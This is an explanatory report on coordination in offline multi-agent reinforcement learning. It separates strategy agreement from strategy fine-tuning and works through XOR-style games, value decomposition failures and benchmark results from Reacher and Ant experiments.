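# Strategy agreement and strategy fine-tuning in offline multi-agent coordination

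## Learning to act as a team from recorded data

Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents (programs that make decisions) on a fixed dataset of recorded interactions, with no new interaction during training. It suits teams that cannot practise safely or cheaply but have records to learn from. Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pandemic in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*. Agents cannot practise on a real pandemic, and a simulator would have to imitate a whole society and its economy, but good records exist of what followed from lockdowns, travel restrictions and vaccination campaigns.

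The same paper, first posted in 2023, divides the problem of learning teamwork from such records into two parts. The agents must settle on one of several equally good ways of doing the task (strategy agreement), and each must adjust its behaviour to its partners' so that the chosen way works (strategy fine-tuning). Explaining these ideas requires some terms from reinforcement learning, which are easiest to introduce with a single agent.

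### One agent and its records

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. The state s describes the environment at a given moment. When the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ and the agent receives a reward r, a number that measures how good the step was. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

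Many methods learn to act from recorded data by estimating a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard recursive form, in which Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's own choice in the next state, s′. An algorithm can therefore use its estimate for the next step to improve its estimate for the current one, but errors in the next step's estimate carry over too.

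Reinforcement learning is usually online, meaning the agent repeatedly runs its current policy, collects the results and updates the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of previously recorded steps (s, a, r, s′). The policy that produced them is called the behaviour policy, and the learner often does not know it. The new policy runs in the environment only after training has finished.

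The simplest way to learn from such a dataset is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation and ignores the rewards. How well the clone performs therefore depends on how good the recorded behaviour was. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that most imitation methods either fail on poor demonstrations or need further interaction to make up for them. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, to look for a policy better than the recorded one.

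### A team with partial views

With several agents the usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as a list of ingredients, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ).
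- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that the joint action **a** leads from state s to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward. There is one reward for the whole team, which is what makes the problem cooperative.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and the function O gives their probabilities. An observation is whatever part of the state reaches that agent, such as the view from one robot's camera.
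- H is the number of steps and γ the discount factor.

Since one observation rarely reveals the whole state, it helps an agent to remember its history hᵢ of past observations and actions. Its policy is then πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). The rule for what the whole team does is the joint strategy (papers also write joint policy or team strategy), and here it is the product of the individual policies:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

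A joint policy of this form is a factorised policy, meaning that each agent draws its action independently of the others, given what it has observed. Two agents with such a policy therefore cannot make a random choice together. For example, if each goes left half the time and right otherwise, and their observations don't indicate which to choose, they go different ways half the time.

Partial views also make the problem much harder to solve exactly. Amato reports that, for finite problems, worst-case computation grows polynomially with problem size when a single controller sees the full state, but roughly doubly exponentially in a Dec-POMDP.

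Most current methods ease this difficulty through centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the agents share all information while training but act on their own observations afterwards. Amato knows of no formal definition of this approach and counts as centralised training any use of information or coordination that is available in training but not at execution. A common form is the centralised critic, a learned estimate of the return that follows a joint action. The critic scores the whole team's actions, the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust each agent's policy (the actor), and after training the actors run without the critic.

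The word "offline" can be confusing because it has two senses. In the literature on centralised training, it can mean only that agents train before execution, with unlimited practice in a simulator. Amato distinguishes this from the stricter sense, learning from a fixed dataset, which this report uses from here on. Barde and colleagues combine the two ideas, and consider it reasonable for learners to share information during the offline phase even if, like cars or robots, they will later act alone.

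### Why offline learners stay close to their data

A value function learned from recorded data is reliable only for situations and actions similar to those in the data. The recursive formula uses the value of the action that the new policy would take next, and a neural network will estimate that value even if the dataset contains nothing like the action. Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error can go in either direction, but a policy that picks the highest-valued action will tend to pick actions whose values are too high. In online training, the agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action and receiving a low reward. With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot try the action, so it cannot correct the error this way.

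In their experiments, they trained a standard algorithm on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One held a million steps with a lot of random variation in the actions, and another came from an expert. For the third, they trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one acted in the environment and produced that data. The agent that didn't control the robot did much worse in every trial. When trained on the expert's data, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged to absurd values.

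Offline methods therefore restrict the learner. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (Jin and Montana, 2026) divides these methods into those that keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy and those that lower the estimated value of actions missing from the dataset. Both give up some possible improvement to keep the value estimates reliable.

The gap in the data is far larger for a team. Five agents with ten actions each have only fifty individual actions between them, but 10⁵, or 100,000, joint actions in every state. A thousand records of one state could show each agent using each of its actions about a hundred times, yet still cover at most one per cent of the joint actions. A joint action missing from the dataset is out-of-distribution, even if the dataset contains each of the individual actions in it. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, picture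 the dataset as scattered points in a huge space. An update that gives every agent its new action at once almost always lands far from all of them.

This problem is more serious when the records come from experts who coordinated closely than when they come from agents that acted independently. Independent agents will have tried many different combinations of actions, but closely coordinated experts will have used a narrow range, so changing even one agent's action can produce a combination outside that range. For example, if two skilled partners always step aside to the same side, sometimes left and sometimes right, their records contain many instances of both moves but never the combination "left, right". Keeping each agent close to its own recorded actions therefore does not keep the team close to its recorded joint actions.

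Better coverage would supply the missing combinations, but Barde and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to make a team. They divide the coordination problem into two parts, strategy agreement and strategy fine-tuning.

### Agreement and fine-tuning

Strategy agreement is the problem of getting all agents to settle on the same one of several optimal but mutually incompatible joint strategies. Suppose two people have to carry a table through a door. One must go first, walking backwards, and it does not matter which, so there are two optimal joint strategies. If both try to lead, or both wait for the other, the table does not move. Complete knowledge of the payoffs does not solve the problem. Even if a critic has learned perfectly that "you lead, I follow" and "I lead, you follow" are worth the same and that the other two combinations are worth nothing, neither carrier has a reason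 to prefer leading.

Once two people carrying a table have settled who leads, they must still walk at the same pace, tilt the table at the same moment and turn it by the same angle. How far one should lift depends on how far the other does. In strategy fine-tuning, agents must "precisely calibrate and adjust their behaviors to one another", as Barde and colleagues put it, so that their chosen joint strategy reaches its best return. A task with only one optimal strategy has no agreement problem, but it can still require a lot of fine-tuning.

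Strategy agreement and strategy fine-tuning are less distinct than their definitions suggest. If the carriers could succeed equally well at a slow or brisk pace, as long as they matched, then choosing a pace would be a small agreement problem within what seemed to be fine-tuning. The distinction works best when the optimal strategies are few and clearly separate, as with the door.

Barde and colleagues illustrate the difference between online and offline learning as a journey across a map of possible policies with two peaks. Online, two agents start somewhere on the map and keep acting together as they learn. When one changes its policy, the other's experience changes too, so its next update responds to its partner's current behavior. This is called co-adaptation. Offline, each agent has to pick a peak and work out the route from data recorded under other policies, which probably includes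 no example of the team's current policies acting together. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) notes that offline agents lack the feedback that lets online agents test and correct a suspected coordination failure.

Later work has adopted this division. *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) restates it in almost the same terms and adds the claim that strategy agreement and strategy fine-tuning both rely on agents adapting to one another during learning. It describes agents as choosing among "compatible" optima, while Barde and colleagues call the optimal strategies incompatible. The two descriptions are consistent, because agents' strategies are compatible when they belong to the same optimum but not when they come from different ones.

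### An older problem and its neighbours

The problem of strategy agreement is much older than offline learning. Barde and colleagues trace their notion of coordination to Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), which studies cooperative games in which all agents have the same utility function. In its model, the multiagent Markov decision process, every agent sees the full state, so a central planner can coordinate the agents by working out the best joint action for each state and assigning each agent its part. Coordination can fail when agents choose for themselves and two joint actions tie for best, because one agent may play its part in the first while another plays its part in the second.

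Boutilier discussed two kinds of remedy. A designer can impose a convention, or social law, such as driving on the same side of the road, or the agents can learn to coordinate. He concentrated on breaking the problem up so that either remedy could work one state at a time. Agents trained on a fixed dataset can't learn by playing together, but they may still be able to use conventions, because a designer who trains all the agents can tell them which optimum to aim for, if the designer can identify the optima. Such a convention would settle strategy agreement, such as who leads through the door, but not strategy fine-tuning, such as how high to lift.

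Two related research problems, easily confused with this one, also concern coordination without joint practice. One is ad hoc teamwork, in which a single agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never trained with, like a player who joins a pick-up football match. Barde and colleagues describe the teammates' behaviour as fixed, so the newcomer need only identify the team's strategy, perhaps from recordings, and adopt it. That is the typical case, but *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the field more widely. Teammates may learn and adapt, but the newcomer cannot control their policies or how they learn. In offline multi-agent learning, the designer trains the whole team, so every agent's policy is still changing and no agent has a settled partner to adapt to.

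Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to do well with partners from a separate training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the players can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, both players should choose it because it is the only one that stands out, and guessing among the other nine yields only about 0.11 on average. Agents that have practised with copies of themselves instead settle on one of the 1-point levers, score perfectly in training, and fail when they meet an agent that has settled on a different one.

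Agents in that setting can practise online without limit, but they cannot know their eventual partners. The members of an offline team, by contrast, can train together and will act together, so choosing the 0.9 lever would needlessly lower their reward. Any of the 1-point levers will do if they all learn to choose the same one, but they have to learn this without ever pulling a lever together.

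## Strategy agreement: choosing the same optimum

The smallest game with this problem has two agents and two actions, A and B. The team earns 1 if the agents choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 0 |

Researchers call it the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It has the same structure as the example of the table and the door, where A corresponds to leading and B to following. The game lasts one step and there is nothing to observe or fine-tune, so a team that scores 0 has failed to agree.

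### Imitating each agent separately

Suppose half the experts in the dataset play (A,B) and half play (B,A), and every recorded pair earns 1. Behaviour cloning trains a separate model of each agent. Each agent played A in half of the records, so its clone plays A half the time. The clones choose independently, so each of the four joint actions has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and the team succeeds only half the time. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee et al., 2023) uses this example to show that a dataset containing only expert play can still lead to joint actions that no expert took. Better cloning would not help, because each clone already reproduces its own agent's behaviour perfectly and only the link between the two agents' choices is missing.

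The clones fail to coordinate less often when the mixture is uneven. If a share p of the records follow one convention and the rest follow the other, the clones succeed with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 0.82 when p is 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 0.5 when the two conventions are equally common.

Larger teams do much worse. Suppose n agents learn from an even mixture of k conventions, each of which gives every agent a different action, and the team succeeds only if all the agents follow the same convention. The probability that they all pick one particular convention is (1/k)ⁿ. There are k conventions to agree on, so the success rate is

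k × (1/k)ⁿ = k^(1−n)

With two conventions, the probability that all the clones choose the same one is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result for this case in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*. They use the total variation distance between the experts' and the clones' joint policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of joint actions. For n agents this distance is 1 − 2^(1−n), which equals the clones' failure rate and approaches its maximum of 1 as the team grows.

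Qiao and colleagues give several reasons to expect real datasets to mix conventions like this. Agents that train together online tend to settle on one convention, but recorded data are expensive, so people pool demonstrations from different teams. Records of large teams also often omit the agents' identities. If two interchangeable robots swap roles between recordings, even a team that always uses one strategy can appear to use two.

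### Shared and separate policies

Many multi-agent methods train one network for all the agents, which saves parameters and pools the agents' experience. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this practice, called parameter sharing, cannot solve the XOR game. If the shared policy plays A with probability α, the two agents choose different actions with probability 2α(1 − α). The expected return is therefore at most 0.5, at α = ½, while the optimal return is 1.

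Separate policies can do better, because one agent can always play A and the other always B. Fu and colleagues also prove that agents with separate policies can learn to do so by policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts each policy in the direction that raises the expected return. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays A, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected return is

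p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Raising p changes this return at the rate 1 − 2q, so agent 1 gains by playing A more often whenever agent 2 plays A less than half the time. If agent 2 favours B, agent 1 moves towards A, which gives agent 2 a reason to play B even more often. When both probabilities are exactly ½, neither agent has a reason to change, but randomness in the sampled training data soon moves the probabilities away from ½.

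The proof assumes online training, in which q describes agent 2's current behavior. Policies trained by behavior cloning do not gain the same advantage from being separate. In the even expert dataset, both agents have the same recorded action frequencies, so two separate networks learn the same 50/50 distribution over actions.

Matsunaga and colleagues found the same weakness in a longer task called Bridge, where two agents must pass each other on a bridge with room for only one. In their version both agents start on the bridge, so one has to retreat while the other crosses. The dataset held 500 optimal crossings with an average return of −1.26, and which agent went first varied. Agents cloned separately from this data, each with its own network, did worse, averaging −2.21 over five training runs with different random seeds.

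The problems caused by parameter sharing have simple remedies. In online training on the original Bridge task, Fu and colleagues' shared policy averaged −0.64, but it reached the optimum of −0.48 when its input included each agent's identity number. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) instead uses structured random masking to make a shared policy treat otherwise identical agents differently. The resulting policy succeeded every time in the XOR games it was trained on. The limit of 0.5 therefore applies when agents share a policy and nothing distinguishes them.

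### Giving each agent its own values

Unlike cloning, value-based methods use the rewards, which should help, since mismatched actions earn nothing. But a separate value for every joint action soon becomes impractical as teams grow. Value decomposition avoids this by building the team's value estimate from one estimate per agent:

Q_tot(s, **a**) = f(Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ); s)

In the simplest version, f adds the individual values. Designers choose f to satisfy the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, which means that the agents select the team's best joint action when each maximises its own value. If the values are right, agents can therefore act alone after training and still choose the best joint action.

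Matsunaga and colleagues describe a small XOR dataset on which this goes wrong. It records a reward of 0 for (A,A) and 1 for both (A,B) and (B,A), and does not contain (B,B). A sum of individual values fits these records perfectly if each agent gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 1:

| Joint action | Recorded reward | Q₁ + Q₂ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| (A,B) | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
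| (B,A) | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| (B,B) | none | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |

Both agents choose B, and the team scores 0, even though the training error is zero. Any other additive function that fits the data would lead to the same mistake, because it must value (B,B) at the value of (A,B) plus the value of (B,A) minus the value of (A,A), which is 2.

The error can lead agents to choose the worst joint action in a game. Matsunaga and colleagues trained several methods on the same three joint actions in Penalty XOR, a variant in which (B,B) earns −2, the lowest reward. One of them, ICQ (implicit constraint Q-learning), learned to choose (B,B). ICQ is an offline method that estimates values using only recorded actions, but its multi-agent critic uses value decomposition.

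Agents that learn entirely separate values reach the same result. In the three-record dataset, each agent's partner plays A two-thirds of the time. An agent that expects this to continue calculates that B will earn 2/3 and A 1/3, so both agents choose B.

Adding the missing joint action to the dataset removes the false prediction of 2, but the values are still wrong. With all four joint actions equally common, the closest additive fit gives each of them a value of ½, and neither agent has a preference. Fu and colleagues prove that no other choice of f that satisfies IGM can represent the game's payoffs. If agent 1 values A above B, agent 1 must play A in every optimal joint action, which wrongly excludes (B,A). The same argument applies to any other preference by either agent. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions get the same value. Fu and colleagues also fitted three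 decomposition methods, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, to the payoff table, and none reached zero error.

A team can still act well when its values are wrong. If a fit happens to favour A for agent 1 and B for agent 2, the agents play (A,B) and earn the full reward, even though the value of (B,A) is too low. Value decomposition can also help when one joint action is better than the rest. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) describes a two-agent game whose best joint action, (1,1), is rare in the data. Policies trained without value guidance gave all four joint actions nearly equal probability, while policies trained under the IGM condition gave (1,1) a much higher probability. The condition works worst when the best strategies are tied, because the individual values must then favour one of them arbitrarily or favour none.

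### The mismatch set

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Policy Agreement*, give a formal definition of the combinations that go wrong. Let Π(s) be the set of optimal joint actions in state s. The mismatch set is

Mismatch(s) = {**a** : **a** ∉ Π(s), and for every agent i there is some **ã** ∈ Π(s) with ãᵢ = aᵢ}

A joint action belongs to the mismatch set if each agent's action is part of some optimal joint action, but the combination is not optimal. In XOR, Π contains (A,B) and (B,A), so the mismatch set consists of (A,A) and (B,B). If a state has only one optimal joint action, the mismatch set is empty, because the agents' parts can only combine into that joint action.

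A mismatch is different from an out-of-distribution joint action. In the three-record dataset, (A,A) is a mismatch even though the data contain it, while (B,B) is both a mismatch and out of distribution. More complete data can therefore reduce the number of out-of-distribution joint actions without preventing mismatches. Hedman and colleagues likewise argue that covering each agent's individual actions cannot ensure a consistent joint strategy.

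The definition misses coordination failures that involve near-optimal conventions, though. Suppose one convention yields a reward of 1 and another 0.99. Only the better one is optimal, so the mismatch set is empty, but clones trained on an even mixture of the two will still fail to coordinate half the time. The definition also ignores how much reward is lost in a mismatch, whether 0.01 or all of it.

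Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on three XOR datasets, with five seeds each. BCQ and CQL are offline methods first designed for single agents. AlberDICE, which Matsunaga and colleagues developed, updates one agent at a time. Zhou and colleagues' own method, CPA, gives the agents a common key for selecting the same joint action.

| Joint actions in the dataset | Cloning | BCQ | CQL | ICQ | AlberDICE | CPA |
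|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B), (B,A) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.80 for cloning is consistent with the calculated success rate of one half. Each agent in this test always took its most probable action, so small random differences in training broke the tie permanently, and each team either always succeeded or always failed. Four successes in five runs give 0.80, which is not unusual when each run has an even chance of success. On the three-action dataset, A is the most common action for both agents, so clones that always take their most probable action play (A,A) and score 0. A critic that adds individual values favours (B,B), which also scores 0.

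In the last row, the dataset contained every joint action, yet none of the four methods on the left was reliable, so missing data cannot fully explain their unreliability.

Zhou and colleagues also tested longer tasks, where better data sometimes gave worse results. In Aloha, where neighbouring agents must avoid transmitting messages at the same time, CQL's score fell from 31 with the poor dataset to 14 with the good one. They attribute such reversals to mismatch, which is plausible. But good datasets also tend to contain a narrower range of behaviour, which makes values harder to estimate, and the scores alone don't show which cause is responsible.

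### A correct critic and undecided actors

Barde and colleagues tested strategy agreement with the Iterated Coordination Game, which reverses the rule of XOR. Two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 otherwise. The datasets came from agents that chose independently. In the favourable dataset both usually went right, in the neutral one both chose at random, and in the unfavourable one agent 1 usually went left while agent 2 usually went right.

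Barde and colleagues compared four methods. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is a single-agent offline method, used here as a central controller that chooses both agents' actions. MAIQL is its multi-agent version, with a centralised critic and separate actors. The third method clones each agent separately, and the fourth is their own MOMA-PPO, which trains the agents together in a learned simulator. The scores are averages over ten seeds, with standard errors given where the runs differed.

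| | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that agent 1 went right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability that agent 2 went right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average score in the dataset | 0.623 | 0.502 | 0.375 |
| IQL, central control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAIQL | 1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0 |
| Separate cloning | 1 | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0 |
| MOMA-PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agents always took their most probable action, as in Zhou and colleagues' test. Clones therefore scored 1 on the favourable data, well above the recorded average, and 0 on the unfavourable data, well below it.

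The central controller's perfect scores show that all three datasets contain enough information to solve the game. Each includes every combination of directions, so a centralised critic with no restriction on its form can learn all four payoffs correctly. But separate actors cannot tell from these payoffs alone which optimum to choose.

A small calculation shows how actors can fail even with a perfect critic. On average, 16 records from the unfavourable dataset contain 3 in which both agents go right, 3 in which both go left, 9 in which agent 1 goes left and agent 2 right, and 1 the other way round. IQL and its relatives train an actor by weighted cloning, so that recorded actions with higher estimated values count for more. Suppose a record of successful coordination counts ten times as much as a failure:

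- For agent 1, left has a total weight of 3 × 10 + 9 = 39, and right has 3 × 10 + 1 = 31.
- For agent 2, right has a total weight of 39, and left has 31.

Agent 1 therefore goes left, agent 2 goes right, and the team scores 0. Weighting success more heavily would not change this, because the successful records support left and right equally, so the failures determine each agent's choice. A central controller using the same weights compares joint actions instead. It gets 30 for "both right", 30 for "both left", and 9 and 1 for the two failures, so it can pick either of the top two.

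MAIQL's actual critic is less capable than the perfect critic in this calculation. It uses value decomposition, which represents the team's value as a weighted sum of individual values. In the unfavourable dataset, agent 1 usually scored when it went right, and agent 2 usually scored when it went left. The closest additive fit therefore gives its highest value, 1.125, to agent 1 going right and agent 2 going left, a combination that actually earns 0. Barde and colleagues attribute MAIQL's failure to the pressure to stay close to recorded behaviour. The critic's form could have produced the same score, and we cannot tell from this experiment which was responsible.

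On the neutral data, MAIQL did much better than cloning, which surprised Barde and colleagues. They suggest that small numerical errors in the critic made one direction look slightly better than the other. Both actors learn from the same critic, so its errors would push them the same way. This is an accidental convention, and the unfavourable results show that other influences can easily override it.

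A deliberate convention of the kind Boutilier described would be more dependable. In this game, the training procedure could pick one of the critic's two best joint actions, but such an action is much harder to find in larger tasks.

### Two ways to bend an arm

Barde and colleagues also tested a task with continuous movement, a version of Reacher in which two agents each control one joint of a simulated arm. The arm's fingertip must reach a target, and the arm can bend clockwise or counter-clockwise to get there. When they trained teams online, teams with different seeds settled on different bends. They then built a dataset with equal numbers of demonstrations from the two kinds of expert.

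Continuous actions allow another kind of error, in which a simple policy averages two opposite movements and chooses one in between that belongs to neither strategy. If an agent's policy instead settles on one of the two movements, its partner may settle on the other, which *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) identifies as a source of joint actions that no recorded team took. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* that even a more flexible model, a central generative model trained on the whole team's behaviour, can produce actions between two valid strategies.

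The Reacher experiment used three observation settings. With full observation, both agents saw everything. In the independent setting, each agent saw the target and its own joint. In the leader-only setting, both agents saw the two joints but only one saw the target. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to the experts' average. Each result is averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Full observation | Independent | Leader-only |
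|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, central control | 1.07 | – | – |
| MAIQL | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| MATD3+BC | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Separate cloning | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Independent TD3+BC | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Independent CQL | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Independent OMAR | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MOMA-PPO | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

TD3+BC combines value learning with a penalty for departing from recorded actions, and MATD3+BC is the version with centralised training. OMAR adds a wider search for good actions to a multi-agent form of CQL. The three methods marked "independent" train each agent with its own critic.

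With full observation, several methods that use no simulator did very well. Even separate cloning matched the experts, despite an even mixture of incompatible strategies that would have halved its success in XOR. The likely reason is that agents can infer the strategy from the arm's position, a clue they don't have in XOR. Once the arm has started to bend clockwise, the data for that situation comes mostly from clockwise experts, so imitating it keeps an agent that sees both joints on the same strategy as its partner.

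Hiding part of the arm removes much of this help. In the independent setting, cloning fell to 0.76 and MATD3+BC to 0.59. MAIQL still scored 0.92, which is too close to MOMA-PPO's 0.95 to separate them with three seeds. MOMA-PPO led more clearly in the leader-only setting, where the next best method, cloning, scored 0.84.

Barde and colleagues' videos show independent learners adopting incompatible bends, so disagreement did occur. But partial observation also makes the task harder, because an agent that cannot see the target has to infer where to move even if the team has agreed which way to bend. Disagreement also doesn't easily explain all the low scores with full observation, where independent CQL reached only 0.48, less than half the score of clones that had the same data and the same view of the arm.

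## Strategy fine-tuning: fitting behaviour to partners

A team can fall short even when only one joint strategy is optimal and every agent aims for it. The following two-agent game, invented here as an illustration, shows how. Agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and the team earns

R = −x² − y² + xy + x + y

The reward has a single peak at (1,1), where it equals 1. With no rival optimum, the agents need no convention. They do need to fit their choices to each other, because the term xy makes a high x worth more when y is high. Agent 1's best answer to a given y is the point where the reward stops rising with x, which is where −2x + y + 1 = 0. This gives

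x = (1 + y) / 2

and agent 2's best answer to x has the same form.

Suppose both agents know R exactly and learn from records in which each played numbers averaging 0. Each picks the number that would have earned the most against its partner's recorded numbers. That number depends only on the partner's average, so it is 0.5 however widely the recorded numbers vary. Both agents therefore play 0.5, and the team earns 0.75. Better coverage would not help, even if the records included (1,1).

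If each agent instead keeps responding to its partner's current number, their numbers move from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1. The reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94 and then 0.98. The offline agents stop after the first step because their partner's number in the recorded data never changes. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* analyses this kind of update, which it calls best response under data (BRUD).

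The loss depends on how strongly the reward links the agents' actions. If the xy term becomes 1.8xy, the optimum moves to (5,5), with a reward of 5. Agents that respond to a recorded average of 0 still choose 0.5 and earn only 0.95. Without any xy term, 0.5 would be the best choice for both agents and there would be nothing to fine-tune. The loss also depends on the records. In the original game, if both recorded averages equal m, the team earns 1 − (1 − m)²/4, so the loss is very small when the recorded partners already play close to 1.

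In an appendix, Hedman and colleagues remark that many methods would trivially solve a game with a single optimum, since the agents need not choose among competing conventions. They give this as a reason to test strategy agreement on games with several optima, and it is a good reason for that purpose. A single learner that chose x and y together would indeed solve the game above by going straight to (1,1), but agents that respond to recorded partners, the method the appendix analyses, would not. Testing only on games with several optima therefore misses the cases where poor calibration is the only problem.

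Comparison with a single learner can also help recognise the problem in larger tasks. If one learner controlling every agent would avoid a loss with the same data and method, then the loss comes from dividing control among agents. In the invented game, that loss is 0.25.

### Four agents in one robot

Barde and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. Each of four agents controls one leg, which has two joints. The data come from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and were recorded with a single controller moving all eight joints. Barde and colleagues split that controller's observations and actions among the four agents.

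The experiments used four datasets. The random dataset comes from an untrained controller, the medium one from a partly trained controller, and the expert one from a fully trained controller. The full-replay dataset holds everything a controller experienced during training.

With full observation, every agent sees the torso and all four limbs. With partial observation, each agent sees only its own limb, and one agent also sees the torso's height, orientation and velocity. All agents can use their last ten observations and actions.

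A score of 0 corresponds to a random agent and 1 to a reference expert. The scores below are averages over three seeds, with standard errors, and each trained team ran for 100 episodes. These are the results with full observation:

| | Random | Medium | Full-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the dataset | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| IQL, central control | 0.12 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1.22 ± 0.02 | 1.26 ± 0.01 |
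| MAIQL | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.21 | 1.24 ± 0.00 |
| Separate cloning | 0.31 ± 0.00 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 1.20 ± 0.01 | 1.24 ± 0.00 |
| Independent TD3+BC | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.00 | 1.33 ± 0.01 | 1.25 ± 0.02 |
| Independent CQL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.12 | 1.21 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Independent OMAR | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 1.30 ± 0.00 | 1.16 ± 0.01 |
| MOMA-PPO | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 1.29 ± 0.06 | 1.42 ± 0.07 | 1.49 ± 0.01 |

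With partial observation there is no central controller to compare, and most scores collapse:

| | Random | Medium | Full-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIQL | 0.31 ± 0.00 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | −0.16 ± 0.01 |
| Separate cloning | 0.31 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Independent TD3+BC | 0.31 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.00 |
| Independent CQL | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
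| Independent OMAR | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| MOMA-PPO | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.19 | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.18 ± 0.00 |

### Steering with one leg

Under partial observation, the teams that Barde and colleagues trained without a simulator ran in circles. The controller in the recordings saw the torso and moved all four limbs, so it could use all of them to correct the robot's heading. When four agents share the robot, only one can see the heading, and it has to correct for the others with its own leg. The recorded controller never had to do this, so copying how it moved that leg is not enough.

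MOMA-PPO's agents, which practise together in a simulator learned from the data, did find this behaviour, and the agent that sees the torso "steers" the whole robot in the right direction. This is the experiment's best evidence of fine-tuning, because the right movement for the steering leg depends on what the other three legs are actually doing.

However, the evidence consists of videos and total scores. Barde and colleagues did not measure how the steering leg responds to its partners. The three runs on the medium dataset also differed widely, with a standard error of 0.19. On expert data, MOMA-PPO scored only 0.18, barely more than independent TD3+BC. Barde and colleagues attribute this low score to the narrow range of the expert recordings, because a simulator cannot learn from them what happens when the robot moves in other ways.

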